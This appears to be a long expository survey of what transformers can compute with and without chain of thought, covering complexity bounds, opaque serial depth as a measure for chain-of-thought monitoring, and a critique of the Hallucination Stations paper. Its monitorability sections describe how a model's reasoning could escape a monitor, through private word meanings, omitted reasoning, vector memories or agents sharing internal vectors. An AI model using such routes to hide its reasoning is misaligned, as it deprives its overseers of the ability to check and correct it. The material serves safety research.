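A logarithmic number of steps adds no computational power because so few texts of that length exist. With a vocabulary of two symbols, ten steps allow 1,024 texts, and in general the number of possible texts is a fixed power of n. A circuit can therefore contain a copy of the model for every possible text. Each copy checks in parallel whether every token in its text is the one the model would have written next, and the circuit takes its answer from the copy that passes. This makes the circuit larger, but its depth is still constant.

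A logarithmic number of layers was enough for the swaps because each layer updates the vectors at every position at once. A written step adds only one token, so a model that used the pairing method in writing would have to write out 999 intermediate results, about as many as if it went through the list.

The lower part of the table comes largely from Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They compared transformers with Turing machines, the standard simplified model of a computer, which has a finite set of internal states and reads and writes a long tape one cell at a time. Write TIME(t) for the problems that such a machine solves in about t steps, and CoT(t) for those that a transformer solves with about t written steps. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

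TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The squared terms in t² + n² arise because every new token attends to all earlier ones. When t is polynomial in n, so is t² + n², and the two bounds meet at polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that this equality has limited practical use, because running so many passes through a large model would probably take too much computation. Their construction for connectivity in a network with one-way links takes about n² steps, or about a million for an input of 1,000 tokens.

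For the left side, the transformer has to imitate the machine, and each token it writes records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. No token holds the tape. At each step the transformer reconstructs the one cell it needs from the record:

1. It adds up the moves so far, which gives the current position on the tape.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the machine was in that position.
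3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote then.

Suppose the machine writes *a* in cell 0 and moves right, writes *b* in cell 1 and moves right, and writes *c* in cell 2 and moves left. The moves add up to +1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the machine is at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote *b*, so it now reads *b*. If it had never visited the cell, it would read the symbol from the original input. Computing the position is difficult because attention produces averages instead of sums, so the same position is represented differently at step 3 and at step 50. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this by rescaling the vectors so that the denominator cancels. A finite-state machine has no tape, so imitating one requires only the first part of the record, the state, as with the five objects.

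The bounds above don't settle whether slightly more steps always help. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that they do. For any reasonable budget of r ≥ n steps and any ε > 0, some problem can be solved with about r^(1+ε) steps but not with any constant multiple of r.

The proof starts from a 1965 theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. Combined with Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds, this shows that r⁹ steps achieve more than r steps. Le and colleagues narrow the gap by contradiction, supposing that r^1.01 steps achieve no more than r. Adding filler symbols to the input makes a large budget smaller relative to the input's length, and they use this to show that r^1.02 steps would then achieve no more than r either, nor would r^1.04, and so on. After ten rounds the exponent exceeds 9, which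 contradicts the earlier result.

This result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but it only establishes that such problems exist, and they may not be problems anyone cares about. Because the definition ignores constant factors, the theorem can't be used to determine whether 2,000 tokens are better than 1,000 on a particular question. Le and colleagues leave open the case of budgets smaller than n.

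### Problems that need many steps

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved lower bounds on the number of chain-of-thought steps needed for particular problems. The proofs don't rely on any unproven conjecture, but they apply to a simplified transformer in which each attention head (one of the parallel units that compute the averages in a layer) attends to exactly one position.

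Amiri and colleagues' basic example is parity, whether a string of n bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The obvious chain of thought writes the running parity after each bit and takes n steps. To show that no chain is much shorter, they fix some of the input bits so that the attention heads focus on them. They prove that this can leave most bits open while making every internal value depend on only a few open bits, a number that doesn't grow with n. Fixing the few bits that the next written token depends on then determines that token. If the chain is much shorter than the input, one can determine every token in it, including the answer, while a large share of the bits are still open. But flipping any open bit changes the parity, so the answer cannot already be determined.

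Whether a string is all ones also depends on every bit, but a single attention head can check this by looking for a zero. Amiri and colleagues show that every yes-or-no question about finite-state machines needs either no written steps or a number proportional to n. Multiplication, finding a median and graph connectivity also need a number of steps at least proportional to the size of the problem, and the chains that Amiri and colleagues construct are within logarithmic factors of the minimum.

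Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 bits, leaving some of the running totals out of the chain of thought. The models still succeeded when they wrote down about every third total, but not when they wrote far fewer, so a chain can shrink by a constant factor and not much more. Replacing the totals with rows of dots helped much less, even when there were far more dots than input bits. Extra passes therefore help little unless the text they produce carries a partial result forward.

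The simplification matters here. Parity is in TC0, and a transformer that averages over many positions can in principle compute it in one pass, but trained transformers struggle with it on long inputs. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning weights for a function whose output changes whenever any one input bit flips.

### One long chain or many short ones

A developer with 100,000 tokens to use could generate one long chain of thought or 100 independent short ones followed by a vote. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, compared the two on a version of graph connectivity. The model gets a network made of two separate pieces, along with a starting point and two possible destinations, and must decide which destination is in the same piece as the starting point.

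They proved that one chain of polynomial length solves this problem, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin toss. The vote fails because each short chain stays inside TC0, and combining them adds only one majority gate. The proof assumes the conjecture that TC0 doesn't contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory.

The stronger claim, that matching one long chain can take exponentially many short ones, comes from a simplified model in which each step reveals the neighbours of one point and the search can only continue from points already found. The network is a series of d junctions, each joined to the next by a short road and one twice as long, and the search cannot tell the two roads apart in advance. If a short road has length l, the shortest route has length dl. A search with slightly more than 2dl steps nearly always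 succeeds. With slightly fewer than 1.5dl steps, which is still well above the length of the shortest route, it beats guessing by a margin that shrinks exponentially with d, so the number of chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that these restrictions apply to transformers.

They therefore trained small four-layer transformers on similar networks with dead ends added. Models trained to write only the shortest route could not look ahead, so they in effect guessed at each junction. With five stages, a random walk takes the shortest route once in 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 768 attempts, and these models found a valid route in 0.0% of cases. Models trained to write out the whole search, including wrong turns, always found one. If short chains succeed once in 768 attempts, a 90% chance of at least one success would take about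 1,770 chains, compared with about 110 for three stages. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested repeated sampling at three stages, and the results followed the formula.

Three openly available models with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly. They needed roughly 1,000 tokens in a single chain before they did better than chance, and voting helped only after that point. Beyond a certain length, extra chains were a better use of tokens than a longer one. The advantage of length also depends on the problem. Mirtaheri and colleagues chose connectivity because it seems to need sequential work.

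### From the theorems to actual models

These theorems concern what a model can compute with some setting of its weights, not whether training finds that setting. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the results of training largely matched the theorems. On tasks thought to need sequential work, such as composing rearrangements and evaluating logic circuits, models without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed, while models with one succeeded once they had a few layers.

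*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent, the usual training method, can teach a one-layer transformer to track an object through a series of rearrangements by writing out the steps. But the trained model handles only lists of rearrangements up to a constant multiple of the length it trained on. In a simpler kind of task, where exactly one move leads from any state to any other, the same training carries over to far longer lists. For the harder task, repeatedly retraining the model on its own solutions to problems that double in length each round extends the limit.

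The theorems also assume that every step is correct. A model that makes a mistake in one step in 1,000 completes 1,000 swaps without a mistake only 37% of the time. One mistake makes the final order wrong, even if every later swap is correct, because applying the same swap to two different orders always gives two different orders.

The finite context window sets another limit, which Kolaitis and Sengupta deliberately leave out by allowing inputs of any length. They give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real window. If each swap takes one token to read and each new order takes one token to write, 128,000 swaps fill that window. Strictly speaking, a model with a fixed context window is a finite-state machine with an enormous number of states, so the last two rows of the table don't apply to it unless it has storage elsewhere.

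Feeding the output back changes only how many passes the model runs. Each pass is still limited to what TC0 circuits can do, and no information about the answer comes in from outside, since the list of swaps already determines the final order, just as a number determines its prime factors. The limit on one pass therefore becomes a requirement on the length of the chain, which is about one token per swap for the five objects and at least proportional to n for parity in the hard-attention model. Because these tokens are readable text, the same limits are of interest to people who want to monitor the model's reasoning. Anyone arguing that an agent can never do more than one of its passes can would have to explain why the agent cannot run more passes.

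## Opaque serial depth: how much a model can compute between readable steps

A transformer has to write down part of any calculation too long for one forward pass, and people can then read what it wrote. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases a safety argument on this. It proposes that an automated monitor read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of intended misbehaviour, so that someone can block or review the action. The limit on one pass would then protect people from the whole system, because a model could not plan anything complicated without leaving a written trace.

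### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

In a transformer, the internal vectors computed at one position can influence later positions only at higher layers. A vector computed at layer 10 for token 50 can affect layer 11 at token 900, but no connection carries it back to layer 5. A path through the internal vectors therefore passes through the layers at most once, however long the text is. Any longer chain of dependent steps has to go through a written token, which the model processes starting from the first layer.

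Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to reason in writing and its tendency to do so. Only the need comes from the architecture. Models often write out their intentions on tasks they could do silently, which a monitor can use, but further training could remove that tendency.

Korbak and colleagues argue that for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that by default humans can understand it. The claim that humans can understand it is empirical. It rests on models learning to write by imitating human text, and nothing in the architecture stops a model from giving its words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues also concede that a chain of thought could contain the harmless part of the reasoning and omit the rest, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based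 on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers who want to base a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) on monitoring would need evidence that the model cannot cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone.

### Counting the steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest calculation a system can do without passing through anything people can read. The paper treats the whole computation as one circuit instead of using the simpler method of counting layers, because it is unclear what should count as a layer in an unfamiliar design. The circuit's wires carry numbers rather than single bits, and each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a simple function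 to one. Some points in the circuit are marked as readable, always including the prompt and the final output. The depth is the largest number of gates on any path from one readable point to the next.

Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one whose size is at most polynomial in the number of the model's parameters. Without the size limit, any model would count as shallow, because a circuit could store a table of answers to every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound on the depth, and the model's own code describes such a circuit. Multiplications that don't depend on each other happen in parallel and count as one level. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n levels, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs.

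Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a function, which takes 2 levels. The second multiplies, adds four numbers (2 levels) and applies a function, which takes 4 levels. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3 levels, for a total of 9.

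The same bookkeeping works for Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, has 26 layers. In 22 of them each position attends only to a window of 512 tokens, and each of these layers adds 169 levels. The other four attend to the whole context of T tokens and add 151 + 2 log₂ T each. Turning tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into a prediction at the end takes 48. This gives

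depth ≤ 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

or 4,490 at the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens. Doubling the context would add only 8.

| Model | Layers | Bound worked out by hand | Bound from the automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The calculator takes seconds to do what takes a person hours, but it follows the code literally and misses shortcuts. For example, it counts adding a constant as a separate step when the circuit could include the constant in the preceding sum.

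A depth of 4,490 does not mean 4,490 steps of reasoning, since 124 of the 169 levels in a typical layer of Gemma 3 1B come from adding up long lists of numbers. The bound also holds for any weights, including random ones, so it cannot show how much of the available depth a trained model uses. To use the bound to conclude that a model cannot plan a cyberattack silently, we would also need to know the minimum depth such planning requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve a general class of planning problems. This is some reason to expect models to struggle with long silent plans, but it doesn't rule out any particular plan.

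### One model with two depths

DiffusionGemma, another Google model, starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together in up to 48 rounds, rather than writing one token at a time. Each round passes on the current tokens and, for every position, a vector that blends the candidate tokens in proportion to their probability. People can read the tokens but may not be able to read the vectors.

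In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran the automatic calculator both ways at a length of 256,000 tokens. They compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it was adapted from.

| Model and assumption | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, written tokens readable | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between rounds readable | 23,571 |
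| DiffusionGemma, states between rounds unreadable | 608,016 |

If the states are readable, each path ends after one round and DiffusionGemma is 1.1 times as deep as Gemma 4. If they are not, each path runs through all 48 rounds and it is 28.6 times as deep, though the weights and the computation are the same. The two figures imply that each extra round adds 12,435 levels. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which by this arithmetic gives about 160,000 to 210,000 levels if the states are unreadable, still eight to ten times the figure for Gemma 4.

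To find out which count is fairer, Engels and colleagues removed information from the vectors. They kept only candidate tokens with a probability above 3% at each position, and performance on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. They then examined the remaining candidates on 800 user prompts. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% were tokens that ended up at or near the same position in the final text, or tokens with similar meanings. The vectors thus seem to carry mostly short lists of guesses. However, when the researchers kept the eight likeliest candidates regardless of probability, many of those in late rounds fitted no category. They also warn that these findings depend on how Google designed and trained this model, and that heavy reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful outcomes) could make a later model more opaque.

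Readable intermediate states help a monitor only if someone saves them. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In a successful run, it wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". Someone reading only the finished answer would not see the 3. The figure of 23,571 is therefore relevant only to a monitor that can read every round.

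### Deciding in advance what counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the choice of readable points to judgement, and suggest two ways to inform it. One is to test whether people or other models can answer questions about the computation from what is written at those points. The other is to ask what training optimised those points to do. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turn the second into a fixed rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They call the result NLS depth, for depth between points rooted in natural language. A point in the circuit counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

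- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- Virtually all the possible outputs are tokens that got their meaning from that training.
- Nobody has since modified the model to use the tokens as a code for something else, such as another model's internal vectors.
- Training never passed gradients, the signals used to adjust the weights, back through the point as if it were an ordinary internal value.

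A developer can apply this rule before training begins, using only the architecture, the training recipe and the intended deployment configuration. But the measure doesn't depend on the text the model actually writes. If reinforcement learning made a model's chain of thought unintelligible, its NLS depth would stay the same. A low depth also doesn't show that the model used the reasoning it wrote down. Checking either of these things requires tests of the text itself. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate scores for the text's legibility and its coverage, which is roughly how much of the expected reasoning it contains.

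The rule sometimes classifies models differently than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do. Several research groups have built models that feed a blend of possible tokens into the next pass instead of a single chosen token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call these blends readable, because they are made of ordinary tokens and only a few of the possible lines of reasoning seem to matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw a blend when it was trained on text. By their count, 1,000 such steps would make the system about 1,000 times as deep. They also class DiffusionGemma as deep, and although they consider the work on reading its vectors worthwhile, they expect such methods to become less effective as models grow.

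For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. An 80-layer model with 8,192 numbers per vector and a context of 131,072 tokens comes to 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. The number of layers matters most, and across open-weight models (those whose weights are public) NLS depth did correlate strongly with layer count. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeded 17,000. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active in each pass. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth would double only every three to four years. Developers have instead made models do more sequential work by letting them write more.

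Two models stood out. Kimi-K3 has a partly recurrent design, which Sheffield and colleagues consider somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure is high because a normalising routine runs twice in each of its 61 layers and adds 100 levels each time, or 12,200 in all. The routine takes in 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it cannot do any hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call the high score a flaw in their definition.

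The figures also depend on how hard someone has looked for a shallow circuit. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a bound of 4,490 by hand, and Sheffield and colleagues lowered it to 1,954, partly by allowing each gate to do more. Both are valid upper bounds under their own definitions. A figure for a secret model is therefore hard to interpret alone, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting it as a multiple of the figure for a public model, calculated the same way.

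### Memories, recurrent states and tools

The argument that reasoning must surface in text assumes that text is the only route from the top of the model back to the bottom. Additions to the model can open other routes:

| Addition | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stored as readable text | No change | No change |
| Memory stored as vectors | No limit in terms of the model's size and context length | Set by the longest chain of stored vectors |
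| Vectors fed back in place of written tokens | One pass times the number of steps | One pass times the number of steps |
| Recurrent state passed along the text | Bound grows in proportion to the text's length | Moderate increase for some designs, very large for others |
| Tool reached through text | Depends on whether the circuit includes the tool | Outside the system |

An agent with a vector memory can read an entry, process it and write back the result, then repeat this in every later session, so no fixed number of layers limits the sequential work behind an entry. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that counting every model call or memory write would still give a limit, but probably one too high to be reassuring. Sheffield and colleagues considered exempting very slow loops, such as those that run once a day, because fast loops are more worrying, but their main definition includes slow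 loops.

Recurrent models pass a vector from each token to the next, so an opaque path can run along the whole text as well as up the layers. In some of them, such as Mamba, the updates can be combined in pairs, then the results combined in pairs again, so depth grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. A looped transformer runs its layers several times before writing each token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. Sheffield and colleagues highlight a variant in which loops at different depths share stored vectors. Results from a late loop on one token can then feed an early loop on the next, so the depth grows with every token even though the number of loops per token is fixed.

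Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the computation graphs of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. He did not specify in that sentence whether he meant one pass or a whole transcript, which matters for interpreting the claim. Sheffield and colleagues report that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier OpenAI models. They think greater depth may have contributed but say the cause is unclear.

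Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, with outside verification. It also suggests testing what models can do without written reasoning, which would measure how much of the available depth they use. Such a test can underestimate a model that isn't trying or that needs fine-tuning to show its ability, whereas an upper bound on depth cannot be an underestimate.

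Depth is a poor guide to hidden communication between agents. Exchanging vectors raises NLS depth according to the longest chain of exchanges, while exchanging text leaves it unchanged. But Redwood Research points out that agents could pass a lot of information to one another by sharing parts of their stored internal vectors, while adding little depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the total computation done by any group of models that interact without readable text.

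Sheffield and colleagues don't count people or computers that the model reaches through tool calls as part of the system. The model's request is readable text, so the opaque path ends there. By the same reasoning, a program that keeps its own variables between calls adds nothing to NLS depth as long as only readable text passes in and out. A tool that stored the model's vectors and later returned them would be a vector memory under either definition. With an ordinary tool, a model can write one readable line to start a program that runs a billion steps in sequence before returning a line. The model's NLS depth is the same as if the tool had only looked up the time, and anyone who wants to know what happened between the two lines has to examine the program.

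## The argument that an agent cannot exceed the cost of one pass

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that a language model fails at any task that takes more computation than the model itself performs, and that agents built on the model fail at it too. But if the model can hand a billion steps of work to a program, a limit on its own arithmetic need not limit the agent. Sikka and Sikka posted the paper in July 2025, and it drew little attention until *Wired* covered it. Landymore then reported the claim in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* and noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

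### The fixed price of a pass

The argument starts from attention, in which each position compares its vector of d numbers with the vectors at other positions. For N tokens this takes about N² comparisons of d multiplications each, or N²d operations. The words in the prompt change the numbers that go into the arithmetic but not the amount of arithmetic. Sikka and Sikka measured this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. A prompt of 17 tokens always took 109,243,372,873 operations, whether it asked for an explanation of renewable energy or posed an algebra puzzle.

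That figure is almost exactly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of the model's 3.2 billion weights and each of the 17 tokens. At this length the number of operations grows in proportion to N. The N² term becomes the larger one only for prompts many thousands of tokens long. Sikka and Sikka mention both terms and keep the N² term, which is reasonable for an argument about growth.

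Their Theorem 1 concerns a prompt of N tokens that contains a task of size n, where n is less than N. According to the theorem, if the task takes on the order of n³ operations or more, "an LLM, or an LLM-based agent, will unavoidably hallucinate". This does not follow for tasks of moderate size, even by their own count of N²d operations per pass, where d is the length of the model's vectors. If n is smaller than both N and d, then n³ is smaller than N²d. In Llama-3.2-3B, d is 3,072, so one pass performs enough operations for a task that takes n³ operations at least up to n = 3,072.

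Sikka and Sikka also use "hallucinate" in an unusually wide sense that includes correct answers the model reached without carrying out the task. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI, uses the word for "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". In that narrower sense, a model that says a task is too long for it has not hallucinated. The wider sense makes the theorem hard to test, because a right answer could always count as an accident.

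### One answer takes many passes

A reply of T tokens takes T passes. Sikka and Sikka describe this correctly, with a separate N²d calculation for each token, but then compare the whole task with one of those calculations. In practice the software keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so Llama-3.2-3B needs about 6.4 billion operations for each new token. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 6.5 trillion operations, 60 times the measured figure. The total also depends on what the prompt asks, since some questions get longer replies.

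A commenter called hwayne made this objection in yonkeltron's *Hallucination Stations* thread on the programming forum Lobsters, writing that the same reasoning would imply a processor can't sort a list, because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem makes the objection precise by showing that a model can solve any problem a Turing machine solves in n³ steps if it writes about n³ tokens. This contradicts Theorem 1 for any model with room to write that many tokens.

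However, hwayne's claim that enough predictions can solve any problem an algorithm can solve holds only if the model never runs out of space. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on an AI system for designing and manufacturing rockets, puts the context windows of leading models at between 128,000 and more than a million tokens. At one token per step, n³ steps fit into 128,000 tokens only up to n = 50, and into a million up to n = 100. A cubic task worked entirely in text can therefore outgrow the window at small n, but this limit depends on the size of the window, not on the amount of computation in one pass.

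### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Le and colleagues also used it for their result on chains of thought. By this theorem, if one time limit grows faster than another by more than a logarithmic factor, some yes-or-no problem can be solved within the larger limit but not within the smaller one.

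The proof constructs such a problem. The input is the text of a program, padded with filler if it is too short. The task is to run that program on its own text for at most the larger time limit and give the opposite of its answer. A computer can do this within the larger limit because a clock cuts the run off. If some program always solved the problem within the smaller limit, then given its own text it would have to answer the opposite of what it answers, which is impossible.

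The argument is sound for a single pass of a given model. Some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about n³ steps, but the model cannot solve them in one pass for all inputs. Unlike the TC0 limit, this result does not depend on an unproven conjecture. But it proves only that such problems exist, and the ones used in the proof are artificial. It does not show that any particular office task is among them.

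Showing that a particular task is hard requires a proof that no faster method exists, and a slow known method doesn't prove that. Multiplying two n × n matrices the way schools teach it takes about 2n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method whose number of operations grows as about n^2.81. Others have since lowered the exponent further, and nobody has ruled out a method that needs barely more than n² operations. One task on Sikka and Sikka's list does have the required proof. The task is to decide whether a Petri net can ever reach a given set of counts. Petri nets are diagrams of counters and rules for changing them, which engineers use to model processes. In 2021 theorists proved that, on any computer, the time this takes can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

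*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses the same kind of construction without a time limit. Given a list of models, it defines a computable function that differs from each model's answer on at least one input, so every model on the list is wrong somewhere. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that a second model acting as a checker is subject to the same theorem, and that no algorithm, whatever its resources, can solve undecidable problems for all inputs. These limits still hold when a model has tools, because an agent with its tools is still a program. They apply to a spreadsheet for the same reason, and a buyer cannot learn from them which tasks an agent will get wrong.

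### Lists, matrices and tours

Sikka and Sikka's first example asks for every string of k tokens from a set of n. With two tokens and k = 20, there are 1,048,576 strings, or about 21 million tokens of output. With k = 100, a machine that printed a billion strings a second would need about 40 trillion years. No system can avoid this, because the answer is too long. However, Sikka and Sikka extend the claim to counting the strings. The count is n^k, which for two tokens and k = 100 is a 31-digit number that can be computed with eight multiplications.

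The second example is matrix multiplication. If the prompt contains both n × n matrices, with at least one token per entry, then N is at least 2n². By Sikka and Sikka's formula, one pass costs

N²d = (2n²)² × d = 4dn⁴

operations, which exceeds the schoolbook method's 2n³ at every size. For n = 100 and d = 3,072, that is 1.2 trillion against 2 million. The surplus doesn't guarantee a right answer, since training may not have found suitable weights. Still, a shortage of operations cannot be the reason for failure. Each pass also has to produce only part of one entry, and an entry is a sum of n products, which TC0 circuits can calculate.

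Sikka and Sikka place the failure at matrices whose dimensions exceed the model's vocabulary size, but vocabulary size has no evident bearing on the matter. Vocabularies usually start at around 50,000 tokens, and two matrices of that dimension would take up 5 billion tokens at one token per entry. A window of a million tokens holds two matrices of at most 707 × 707. A model given the larger matrices would fail because the question would not fit in its window.

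Their third example, about agents, turns on the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. To verify that a proposed trip is the shortest, they write, an agent without shortcuts must compare it with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes. For 20 cities that is about 6 × 10¹⁶. But an exact method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 avoids this comparison. For every group of cities and every possible last city in the group, it stores the length of the shortest path from the start through that group. Paths through a larger group extend the stored ones by one city. When two paths visit the same cities in different orders and end in the same place, the method drops the longer one, and with it every route that begins that way. This takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps:

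| Cities | Possible routes | Steps with the Held–Karp method | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 102,400 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁸ | 0.4 seconds |
| 30 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 1 × 10¹² | 16 minutes |
| 60 | 7 × 10⁷⁹ | 4 × 10²¹ | 130,000 years |

The last row supports Sikka and Sikka's broader point. Every known exact method takes time that grows exponentially in the worst case, and most theorists doubt that a fundamentally faster one exists. But particular maps can be much easier. By 2006, David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues had used specialised software to find a tour of 85,900 points and prove that it was the shortest.

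### Work done outside the model

Sikka and Sikka's step from models to agents is brief. An agent uses a model, the model cannot exceed N²d, and so the agent cannot either. Yet agents routinely do much of their work elsewhere, through tool calls. A count for the whole system needs a term for each source of computation:

operations available = operations per pass × number of passes + operations run by tools

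Sikka and Sikka's bound is the special case with one pass and no tools. If two 500 × 500 matrices are in files on a computer, a model with tools can multiply them by writing a one-line command of perhaps 30 tokens, and a program then performs the 250 million operations in a fraction of a second. The matrices never enter the context, so their size doesn't affect N.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, divides the work in the same way. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Google's Gemini model writes Python programs that can be hundreds of lines long, and a genetic algorithm then varies them to search for better solutions to a mathematical problem. The amount of computation needed to run these programs does not depend on the length of any prompt.

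Tools don't guarantee that the model writes the right command. If a program multiplies the wrong two files, its 250 million operations are correct but useless. The agent's own passes must produce a correct short description of the work, and N²d doesn't measure how difficult that is.

### Checking another agent's answer

Sikka and Sikka add the corollary that for some tasks no model can verify the result. They argue that if solving a problem takes n³ operations, verifying a solution in general takes at least as many, so a second agent cannot check the first. As hwayne points out, this confuses solving with checking. Cook (2025) notes in *Automation and Validation* that checking an answer often takes far less computation than finding it. Factoring the 600-digit number and then checking its two prime factors is an extreme case.

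Matrix multiplication, Sikka and Sikka's own example, also has a cheap check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds described in the 1970s. Let A and B be the matrices and C their claimed product:

1. Pick a list x of n random whole numbers between 0 and 999,999.
2. Multiply B by x, and then A by the result.
3. Multiply C by x and compare.

The two results always agree if C is right, and agree with probability at most one in a million if C is wrong anywhere. The check multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about 6n² operations. For n = 500 that is 1.5 million operations, compared with 250 million to compute the product by the schoolbook method.

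The travelling salesperson problem is a better example for Sikka and Sikka. Adding up the distances on a 20-city route can show that it is shorter than a given length, but not that it is the shortest route. Nobody knows a quick way to confirm that a route is the shortest for every map, so hwayne's point about easy checking does not apply to that claim. For 20 cities, the second agent can find the shortest length with the Held–Karp method and compare the route against it. For 60, it may have to settle for a proof that the route is within, say, 1% of the shortest, if a solver can supply one.

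### Reasoning models and groups of models

Sikka and Sikka say that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, probably don't escape the limit, though they leave a rigorous analysis to later work. First, each pass still does the same amount of computation, and a single reasoning step may need more than that. This is true of badly chosen steps, but Merrill and Sabharwal's construction divides the work of any Turing machine into steps small enough for one pass. Second, models are allowed far fewer reasoning tokens than many tasks require. This is correct for work done in text, and it is the strongest part of the paper. But developers set the token limit and can raise it, so this point is separate from the theorem.

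They also write that their work concerns individual models and that several models together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". This fits poorly with the theorem. Ten models that run one pass each do ten times the arithmetic, but the total still grows with n at the same rate. To get past a limit of order N², a group has to run a number of passes that increases with the size of the task. If those passes count when several models run them, they should also count when one model does, since a single model can write each participant's part in turn until its window is full. The remark also fits poorly with the corollary, in which a second agent adds nothing to the first one's ability to verify. Separate models do have separate context windows, but the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't involve the amount of context available.

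Landymore quotes Vishal Sikka as telling *Wired* that the limitation applies to a "pure LLM" and that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". The paper's discussion also mentions systems that combine models with more rigorous methods. An agent with a code interpreter is such a system, so by Sikka's own account the theorem should not include the phrase "or an LLM-based agent".

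## Tower of Hanoi tests with and without tools

In June 2025, a month before Sikka and Sikka posted their theorem, researchers at Apple started a similar dispute. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that models trained to write long chains of thought failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. Critics replied that the models had failed only because they had to write everything out. The Tower of Hanoi, the best-known of the puzzles, suits this argument well because anyone can calculate the length of a correct answer and check every step.

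### The Apple study

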